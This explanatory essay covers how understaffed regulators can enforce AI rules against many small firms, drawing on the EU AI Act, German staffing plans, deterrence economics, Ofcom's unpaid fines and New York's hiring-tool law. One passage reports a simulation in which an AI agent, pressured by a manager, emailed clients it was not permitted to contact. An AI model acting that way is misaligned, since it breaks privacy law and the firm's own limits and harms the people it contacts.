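# How under-resourced regulators can enforce AI rules against many small actors

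## The problem: few enforcement staff and many small AI deployers

Public authorities enforce artificial intelligence (AI) rules by finding out whether those who make or use AI systems obey the law, and by correcting or punishing those who do not. Public debate mostly concerns the few companies that train the largest models, but the rules cover far more small businesses and individuals, such as shops, clinics, letting agents, recruitment firms and people who sell an app from home. They adopt cheap tools quickly, and the authority that oversees them may have a few dozen employees for a whole country.

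Regulators of workplaces, restaurants and polluters faced this mismatch long before AI, and much of the knowledge about how to handle it comes from them. In AI, the mismatch is easiest to measure under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The Act covers nearly every sector, and official figures exist for both enforcement staff and the share of businesses that use AI.

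### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system, usually bought or rented from a provider, in their own business or service. The Act gives providers and deployers different duties, so an authority has to know which one it is dealing with.

A furniture shop with fifteen employees might rent software to rank the CVs it receives. The software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among the "high-risk" uses, meaning those that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to test and document the system, while the shop has to follow the instructions for use and assign a competent person to oversee it.

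A dental clinic that runs a chatbot on its website has a lighter burden, since patients need only know that they are talking to a machine, and the provider must build the chatbot to make this clear. But if the clinic paid a freelancer to assemble the chatbot from a rented model and runs it under the clinic's own name, the clinic may itself be the provider, and quite possibly no one there realizes it.

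The third case is a person who takes a freely available image model, adds a payment page and sells an app that "undresses" people in photographs. That person is a provider, with no staff, no office and perhaps no real name on the website. One-person providers pose much the same difficulty for an authority as small deployers, because each case is minor on its own and there are a great many of them.

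### Why they are numerous and hard to see

The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20.0 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's official data portal. More than half of that rise came after 2024, when the share was 13.5 percent, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Germany, 37 percent of firms with at least ten employees use AI in 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the federal statistics office. In Finland, the share reached 55 percent in spring 2026, up 17 points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

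Large firms are more likely to use AI, but small firms make up most of the users. In 2025, Ireland's national statistics office, the CSO, found that 17.2 percent of small enterprises, 28.6 percent of medium ones and 57.7 percent of large ones used AI, or 20.2 percent overall. Given these rates, small enterprises must make up between 63 and 79 percent of Irish enterprises that use AI.

These surveys are an imperfect guide to how many actors an authority has to watch. The EU and German figures leave out private individuals and firms with fewer than ten employees, so the person with the image app is not counted. But they include any use of AI, and many uses carry no specific duty. In Ireland the most common use was data mining, which often just means a firm looking for patterns in its own sales.

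The number of deployers rises this fast because a business no longer has to commission software to become one. It opens an account, pays a monthly fee and writes instructions in ordinary language. The deployer, the provider and the underlying model's supplier may be in three different countries, and no physical product crosses a border where customs officers could stop it. The product also keeps changing, because the supplier can replace the model overnight and the deployer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. The results of a test in March may therefore no longer apply in April.

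The standing instructions a deployer gives an AI agent (a model that can search records and send email by itself) can decide whether anyone breaks the law. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. The agent had to send a quarterly update to clients. Of 415 invented contacts, 14 were eligible to receive it under privacy law and the firm's own rules. A simulated manager then sent the agent six messages over a working day, asking for bigger numbers. When the instructions stated who was eligible, the agent wrote to people outside that group in 4 of 15 runs. When they mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15 runs and reached as many as 220 people.

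The firm was fictional and nearly all the runs used one model, so the exact rates mean little for other agents. Whatever the rates, regulators face the difficulty that one customer of a product can break the law while another complies, because of a sentence in a settings page that no outsider can read.

### The steps of an enforcement case

An authority that wants to act against the furniture shop has to get through five steps.

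1. Learn of the actor. Someone complains, or staff come across the shop through a tip, a test purchase or an online search.
2. Establish that the rule applies. Staff work out whether the software is an AI system in the legal sense, whether its use falls into a regulated category, and whether the shop is its deployer or its provider.
3. Prove the breach. Staff obtain records, test the system and show what it did at the time in question.
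4. Sanction. The authority hears the shop's side, then issues an order or a fine that will survive an appeal.
5. Collect or correct. Someone gets the money, or checks that the shop has changed what it does.

A case can fail at any step, and the success rates of the steps multiply. If an authority learns of one violator in ten, can show that the rule applies in half of those cases, and can then prove the breach in half of those, it can sanction at most one violator in forty.

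Establishing that a rule applies can take real work. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and an outsider can hardly judge whether a tool does. The European Commission has issued separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system, on the banned practices, and on which providers and deployers must tell people that they are dealing with AI (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, 2026).

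Violations are hard to prove because the actor or its supplier holds the evidence. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs under the six messages, even with clear instructions, but wrote to them in 4. An inspector who had only the sent emails would have found nothing wrong in most runs. The inspector would have needed the search logs to see how close the firm came to an offence, and a small firm may not keep any.

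When the German government drafted its law for carrying out the Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it estimated how much staff time enforcement would take. The main authority under the law is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. The government planned for the agency to spend 28,480 hours a year on market surveillance (finding and checking AI systems on the market), 9,216 on complaints and 2,656 on fine proceedings. Fine proceedings thus take up about 7 percent of the time planned for these three tasks, the work of one or two people. A further 9,200 hours are planned for tests of high-risk systems.

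These figures are plans, not records of work done. The drafters conceded that officials had struggled to estimate the effort because they had no comparable earlier task to go by. The drafters also declined to give a time for a typical case, because cases vary so much that any figure would be falsely precise. Still, if the proportions are roughly right, a small authority would save little staff time by simplifying fine procedures, but a good deal by finding violators and proving what they did with less work.

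### Staff and budgets

In the same bill the government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 43 posts for the AI Act, 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support such as personnel and IT. The cost comes to about €13.5 million a year, nearly half of it for items such as IT systems, a test environment for companies and a link to the EU's database. The Federal Office for Information Security was to get 13 posts and the federal data protection commissioner 4.6. The final law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever the law names no other authority, so the shop, the clinic and the image app would all normally fall to it.

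Germany's federal states expected to spend about 275,000 hours a year on market surveillance, nearly ten times the Bundesnetzagentur's figure. Those hours cover AI in products that the states already inspect, in state bodies and in the media, but they add little to the supervision of rented office software.

The Bundesnetzagentur has very little surveillance time relative to the number of firms using AI. If Germany has 100,000 firms with ten or more employees, a deliberately low figure, then 37,000 of them use AI at the rate Destatis reports. Divided equally, the agency's entire annual surveillance time comes to 46 minutes for each of these firms. If a proper case takes 100 hours, which is only a guess, the agency can complete about 285 cases a year and reach fewer than 1% of them.

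This arithmetic somewhat overstates the problem. Most AI systems pose limited or no risk, according to the European Commission, and no inspectorate in any field checks everyone. An authority with 285 cases a year could be quite effective if it chose them cleverly and other firms took notice. But it can't rely on the ordinary fear of inspection to make firms comply.

The EU's own enforcement body, the AI Office in the European Commission, is larger but has a different focus. Its staff figures vary with what each source counts. The whole office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July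 2026. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, as cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The safety unit and a second unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people combined in August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Nearly all of those people work on companies far bigger than a furniture shop. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, systems that those providers build on their own models, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).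 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 even for the AI Office's narrower job.

Regulators are short of qualified people as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office struggled to fill senior posts in its early period, including the head of the safety unit. The German drafters also foresaw a shortage of AI specialists, and argued against splitting surveillance among several agencies partly because they would compete for the same people. Soon after the Act passed, three scholars at the University of Groningen, Oskar Gstrein, Noman Halleem and Andrej Zwitter, warned that member states' unequal resources could lead to uneven enforcement, according to The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical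 to AI Act's Impact*. When enforcement began, the European Commission wrote in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

### Which rules authorities can enforce now

The Act's duties take effect in stages, and an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed their order shortly before the main date. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Its largest effect was to postpone the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started in August 2026. Politis and the European Commission now give the following timetable.

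| Date | What takes effect | A small actor whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | An employer whose software reads workers' moods |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Very few |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes; start of active enforcement, including of the earlier rules | The clinic with a chatbot |
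| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; labelling deadline for providers of systems already on the market before August | The person with the image app |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | The shop that ranks CVs |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | A clinic with an AI-assisted surgical robot |

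Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that authorities must consider proportionality when the violator is a small or medium-sized firm.

Because of the postponement, an authority that receives a complaint about the furniture shop's CV software can't yet use the high-risk rules. It could act if the software also inferred applicants' emotions from video, which may fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work. Otherwise the applicant has to rely on older law, such as data protection and equal treatment rules, which a different authority usually enforces.

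The delay gives authorities more time to prepare for the duties that need the most testing and paperwork, but it does little to reduce the number of actors they have to deal with now. Chatbots and image generators are among the cheapest AI products to set up, and the rules for both are already in force. For the next year, finding violators will probably be harder than building cases against them, because a missing notice on a chatbot is much easier to prove than a biased ranking of job applicants.

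## Why large fines do not make up for rare inspection

Economic theory supports using very large fines to make up for rare inspection, but only against violators who have the money to pay. An authority that can inspect fewer than one firm in a hundred might still try this, because the AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million seems large enough to worry even a shop that will almost certainly never be inspected.

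### The deterrence condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating punishment as a cost that a would-be offender weighs against the gain. An actor who cares only about profit multiplies the chance of a sanction by what the sanction would cost. The result is the expected penalty, and the actor obeys the rule when

chance of sanction × penalty ≥ gain from the breach.

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes a polluting firm that installs a filter only if the filter costs no more than the probability of inspection times the fine. This assumes that every inspection uncovers the breach. In practice the authority also has to prove the breach, so the chance of a sanction is lower than the chance of an inspection.

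Suppose a deployer saves €20,000 by ignoring a rule, perhaps by not paying anyone to oversee its CV software. If the chance of a sanction is 1 percent, the fine must exceed €2 million to make obeying cheaper. If the chance is 10 percent, the fine only has to exceed €200,000.

Rare checks with huge fines seem efficient, because inspectors need salaries while writing a larger fine into law costs almost nothing. An authority that halves its inspections and doubles its fines keeps the expected penalty the same and saves half the inspectors' time. Polinsky and Shavell (1990) noted in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* that if every breach caused the same harm, the best fine would be everything the violator owns.

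A more realistic model assumes that the same inspectors come across both minor and serious breaches. In that model, the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, plus the state's cost of imposing it. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and imposing the fine costs the state $3,000, the fine should be $23,000.

But violators cannot pay more than they own. Economists call those with too few assets to pay in full "judgment-proof", a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. If the deployer in the example owns only €50,000, a fine of €2 million costs it no more than a fine of €50,000. At a 1 percent chance of sanction, its expected penalty is €500, against a gain of €20,000. The table shows how high the chance of sanction would have to be for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

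| What the violator can lose | Chance of sanction that offsets a €20,000 gain |
|---|---|
| €2,000,000 | 1 percent |
| €500,000 | 4 percent |
| €100,000 | 20 percent |
| €50,000 | 40 percent |
| €20,000 | 100 percent |
| Less than €20,000 | No chance is high enough |

No small authority can inspect 40 percent of all firms each year. On the rough German figures used earlier (37,000 firms using AI and 100 hours a case), that would take about 1.5 million hours a year, some 50 times the hours the Bundesnetzagentur planned for market surveillance. Inspecting firms with bad records more often raises the chance of inspection only for those firms.

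Higher fines can also make enforcement harder. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that people facing a larger fine have more reason to hide assets and avoid detection. Heyes described models in which firms can spend money contesting penalties. In one, raising the fine for illegal dumping can lead to more dumping, because the firm spends more on lawyers and so expects to pay less. These results are theoretical and don't establish how often this happens.

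Real owners do not calculate like this. A café owner who fears losing her savings may well comply even if her chance of being inspected is one in fifty. Others break a rule because they have never heard of it, so no fine deters them. The model best describes people who know the rule and break it for money, and among them, large fines are least likely to deter those with little to lose.

### Unpaid fines and companies that start again

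Regulators may collect very little of the fines they impose. Between 2015 and early 2019, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed $208 million in fines for illegal automated phone calls, or robocalls, and collected $6,790, about $33 for every million dollars imposed. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox News in *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*.

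Part of the trouble was administrative, because the FCC can impose a fine but cannot enforce it. The Justice Department has to pursue the money, and it can settle or drop the case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which won its penalties in court, did better, collecting $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won since 2004, or 8 percent, according to Gothamist's *The FCC Has Fined Robocall Companies $208 Million But Only Collected $6,790*. The rest went unpaid because many of the callers were individuals or small outfits that could not pay and could easily avoid collectors.

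The FCC later imposed even larger fines, including $300 million on one operation that had made more than five billion calls in three months. Techdirt complained in *FCC Hits Robocall Scammers With $300 Million Fine* that the agency still never collected most of its fines. The FCC has also begun removing phone companies from a database they need to pass calls on, which works whether or not anyone pays a fine.

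A company can escape a fine by closing. The fine is normally owed by the company, not its owners, because the law treats them as separate persons. The owners can set up a second company, move the customers, software and web address to it, and let the first one go into liquidation with nothing left but the debt. Insolvency law allows liquidators to challenge transfers made for too little money, but someone has to pay for the lawsuit. The move is especially easy for a small AI business, which may consist of little more than a domain name, a page of instructions and an account with a model supplier.

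Larger firms can limit their losses in advance. Heyes cited 1992 research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that found evidence that US corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A company that cannot pay a large fine may therefore have rich owners who set it up that way.

By 2018, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had recovered only a little over half of the nearly £18 million in fines it had imposed for nuisance calls since 2010. Directors would close the fined company and carry on under a new name. Since December 2018 the regulator has been able to fine the directors themselves, up to £500,000 each, if they agreed to the breach or let it happen through neglect.

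If directors are personally liable for a fine, they cannot escape it by closing the company. But a director may have little money too, and the regulator first has to identify them. Someone who sells an "undressing" app without forming a company is already personally liable, but that helps only if the regulator can identify them.

### Ofcom's record against small and foreign services

The most detailed recent record of fining small online businesses comes from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, whose requirements include age checks on pornography sites. The law applies to more than 100,000 companies, many entirely outside the UK, and allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026). Ofcom has added 450 people for online safety,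 its chair told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). That is about ten times the number of AI posts planned at the Bundesnetzagentur.

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from the head of Ofcom's online safety work to a House of Lords committee.

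Ofcom collects fines from other industries without much trouble. In the year to March 2026 it imposed £47.2 million in penalties across everything it regulates and collected £47.1 million, according to its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026). Some of the money collected may have been for fines from earlier years. About 97 percent of it came from telecoms and postal companies. Large British firms have bank accounts and property in the country, so Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. In online safety, however, Ofcom began with small services that posed particular risks, and the vast majority of them were abroad, according to Griffiths.

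To collect a fine from a company with no British assets, Ofcom has to find people or property in another country, often with the help of foreign police or private specialists. A foreign court may then have to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately registered in places where company registers reveal little about them.

American courts may refuse to enforce foreign fines. The message board 4chan, one of the fined providers, sued Ofcom in Washington and lost. However, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties in any case. Byrne is an advocate for one side, and the remarks do not bind other judges. But the point about penalties does not depend on free speech, so a European authority that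 fined an AI developer in Texas could face the same obstacle.

Many providers nonetheless changed what they did. Itai Tech, which runs a "nudification" site called Undress.cc, was the first to pay, according to Hoddinott and Storey's *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*. Ofcom had fined it £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. Itai Tech also blocked visitors from the UK (geoblocking). The provider of fapello.com blocked UK visitors too after enforcement began, according to Ofcom (2026), which fined it £630,000 in July.

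AVS Group, which runs at least 18 pornography sites, added age checks to all the sites under investigation. But by March 2026 it had missed the deadline to pay £1.05 million in fines and also owed daily penalties, according to MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026). Of the nine providers that had not paid by October, four had geoblocked the UK and three had changed nothing, according to a political website quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026).

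A site's operator can have good reason to comply with its duties while leaving its fine unpaid. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but only while the site is breaking its duties. Once the site checks ages or shuts out British visitors, Ofcom can't seek a block merely because the fine is unpaid. The threat of losing the British market may therefore have done more than the fines to make operators comply, although their motives are hard to know.

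Compliance also spread beyond the fined companies. By the end of January 2026, 77 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks and another 7 had geoblocked the UK, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). This fits with general deterrence, the effect of a sanction on actors other than the one sanctioned. But the big services had more to lose in Britain than the small ones, and nobody knows how many would have complied without any fines.

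Other firms had only partial information about how little Ofcom had collected in fines. When Ofcom had fined six companies, Hoddinott and Storey reported that it had received £55,000 of about £3 million. Antoniou's *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (2026) noted that Ofcom published its fines but would not disclose whether companies had paid them. Ofcom's accounts, published in July, list £1.1 million received in online safety penalties, but most of that cannot have come from fines under the Act, because providers had paid only £135,000 in such fines by October. In August Ofcom refused a freedom of information request asking how much it had recovered from overseas providers, saying that the law forbade disclosure. Now that Griffiths has confirmed that only two of eleven providers have paid, the next fine may worry other firms less.

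### Sanctions that do not depend on money

An authority can instead order an actor to stop. Under the AI Act it can require a provider to withdraw an unlawful system from the market. The order takes away the future gain from the breach, which may hurt more than a fine. If a deployer saves €20,000 every year by breaking a rule, an order in the first year removes all the later savings. In many countries a person who defies a court injunction can go to prison, so even someone without money has something to lose. But Polinsky and Shavell noted that each additional day in prison costs the state money. Injunctions also work only against people within the court's reach, and the authority still has to prove its case against each actor.

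Another option is to make a company delete what it built unlawfully. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. This hurts a provider that spent a lot on training its own model. It hardly affects the person with the image app, who can download the freely available model again the same day. A deployer that rents its software has no model to delete.

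Blocking works against people whom nobody can identify and companies that own nothing, because the internet providers that carry out the order are inside the country. But visitors can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere, and the operator can open a copy of the site at a new address. Griffiths suggested several changes to the British rules:

- let courts block a site because its provider has not paid a fine;
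- let them issue orders against sites that have geoblocked the UK but could easily reopen;
- allow temporary blocks on reasonable suspicion when the danger is urgent;
- make clear that an order can cover later copies of the same site without a new court hearing.

Blocking a provider that ignores a final fine would close the gap that AVS found. Temporary blocks on suspicion are riskier, because a mistake takes a lawful service offline before anyone has proved a breach. Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that supporters of the Act call Ofcom's enforcement too cautious, while critics say the Act already discourages small, low-risk forums. A power to block quickly would probably satisfy the supporters and worry the forums even more.

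### Lower ceilings for small firms

The AI Act's fines for small firms are also much lower than the headline figures suggest. The maximum for a large company is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A shop with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €30,000 for breaking a high-risk duty and €70,000 for a banned practice. If it saves €20,000 by breaking a high-risk duty, the maximum fine outweighs the gain only if the chance of a sanction is above about 67 percent, even if the shop can pay in full.

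A fine of €15 million would close the shop and put its staff out of work, and the state would still collect no more than the shop owns. Authorities also sometimes punish firms that have done nothing wrong, and Heyes noted that this may lead firms to do more than the rules require to be safe. Small firms often cannot tell whether an AI rule applies to them, so they may give up a useful tool to avoid the risk.

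Ruinous fines also fail to discourage the worst behaviour. Once a firm has decided to break the rules, a fine discourages it from a more serious breach only if that breach costs more. Economists call this marginal deterrence. If a firm would lose everything it has for either omitting a chatbot notice or using a banned practice, the fine gives it no reason to stop at omitting the notice. Punishment also looks arbitrary when an authority ruins one violator and never finds the other ninety-nine.

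According to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?*, Ofcom's guidelines allow it to fine a small service proportionally more if deterrence calls for it. The law firm notes that Ofcom set the same £20,000 fixed penalty for 4chan, which had hundreds of thousands of monthly British users, and for a file-sharing site with 855.

The AI Act's cap on fines works reasonably well for the furniture shop, where AI is a small part of the business. A fine of up to €30,000 can take back the €20,000 that the shop saved and add up to €10,000 more. The cap works badly when the whole business depends on breaking the rules. If the person with the image app earns €40,000 a year from it and counts as a small firm, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €2,800. Unless a criminal court can confiscate the rest, the person keeps 93 percent of the revenue even after paying in full, so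 an authority that wants to end the business has to get the app off the market.

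## Finding out who is covered and who is breaking the rules

An authority can order a shop to change its practice or get an app off the market only if it knows the shop or app exists. The cheapest way to find out is to wait for complaints. New York City relied on complaints to enforce the first law anywhere that required bias audits of commercial hiring software, and both academic researchers and state auditors have examined the results.

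### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool in the city only if

- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year;
- a summary of the results is on the employer's website;
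- candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice, including which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it picks 48 percent of the men and 47 percent of the women, the ratio between the two rates is about 0.98. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows a tool with a poor result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a violation that continues for a year could cost just under $550,000.

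The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It is mainly a consumer and labour agency, and hiring software was new to it. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a city council committee that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to make up for this.

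The department's rules make it hard to know which tools are covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two shops rent the same program for ranking CVs. One bases 40 percent of its decision on the program's score, 30 percent on experience and 30 percent on an interview, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30 percent and experience 40 percent, so the law does not apply. Applicants see the same web form in both cases, and either shop could change whether the law applies by adjusting the weights in a spreadsheet.

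Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to tell anyone its decision. The law has no procedure for challenging that decision, and the department keeps no central collection of audits. The software suppliers, who know which employers rent their tools, have no duties under the law.

### What 155 investigators could and could not find

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for signs that employers were complying, for a study published as *Null Compliance* (2024). They acted as job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but sent no applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

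Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. Only 11 employers had both. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates and from leading internship providers, so the rates may not hold for restaurants or corner shops. Small firms without lawyers probably publish even less.

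These figures do not mean that 95 percent of employers broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases when outsiders cannot tell whether an actor is breaking a rule because they cannot tell whether the rule applies to it. They listed seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The right-hand column below compares each reason with the text of the law and the city's rules.

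| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
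| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It has published the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders could not check. One employer had published an audit along with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law, so it was complying in a way that a search of its website could not have detected.

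Some employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. If it shows bias, it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, which may cost the employer far more than a fine under Local Law 144. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

The AI Act leaves similar room for judgment. The provider of a system on the high-risk list can conclude that the system does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into folders, and so is exempt from the high-risk duties. Systems that profile people can't use this exception, so most software that ranks CVs should be covered. But an authority would still have to find out what the software does to check whether a provider had judged correctly.

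Unlike a student, an authority can demand answers. DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A short letter asking an employer how it uses its software could remove most of the doubt about that employer, if the answer is honest. The department would still have to decide which employers to write to.

### Why waiting for complaints failed

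Before complaining, a rejected job applicant has to know that software assessed her, that a law covers it, that the employer broke that law, and where to report it. The first is the hardest to find out, because employers who break the law leave out the notice that would tell her.

People rarely complain, even about violations they can see on their own payslips. In *Why Complain?*, David Weil and Amanda Pyles (2005) compared complaints to the US Department of Labor with survey estimates of how many workers were illegally denied overtime pay. They estimated that there was one complaint for about every 130 violations. The industries with the most complaints were often not those with the most violations, so an agency that follows complaints can miss the industries where violations are most common.

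In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 over the law's first two years. The auditors posed as members of the public and phoned 311, the city's general information and complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that operators misrouted 75 percent of the test calls, which never reached the department. One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer she was accusing, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

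Mayuga testified in June 2025 that her department had not received a significant number of complaints. The phone line was evidently part of the reason. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department had not looked into why complaints were so rare and had done little ongoing outreach to tell people about the law.

The department checked for violations itself once, reviewing the audits of 32 companies, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had published the results. Nobody has established how many of these were actual violations. The department probably found fewer because its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office,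 which had agreed to help.

How the department chose companies was a bigger problem than how well it reviewed them. It took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had published nothing, so an employer could lower its chance of a check by ignoring the law.

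In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources obliged it to rely mainly on complaints. The first argument is weak, because an agency that looks only at complaints and published audits will see little evidence however many employers break the law. The second is more serious, although one search of all 391 employers, at 30 minutes each, would take one person only about 196 hours, or five weeks. Staff would then spend longer questioning hundreds of employers that have published nothing and working out which of them are covered.

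The sources disagree on whether the department was legally allowed to investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as possible only after a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law lets the city's lawyers bring any proceeding needed to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first. The department also defended itself by citing a lack of resources, not a lack of legal power.

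### What the department has done since

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, consult the technology office, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Better complaint handling will help applicants who already suspect a violation, but the refusals leave most of the problem of detecting violations unsolved.

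The department has changed a good deal since then. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a sharp turn towards litigation. The department has since gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division. The city's new data researchers helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

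Levine has also set out a strategy for AI that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But the department's best-known cases of 2026 concerned delivery workers' pay, hidden fees and employment agencies. It is unclear whether the department has fined any employer under Local Law 144.

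### Compulsory registers

In one week of February 2026, as part of its campaign against abusive employment agencies, the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered businesses across the city (DCWP, 2026). It could do this because it had their names. To enforce Local Law 144 the same way, it would need a list of employers that use hiring software, and no such list exists.

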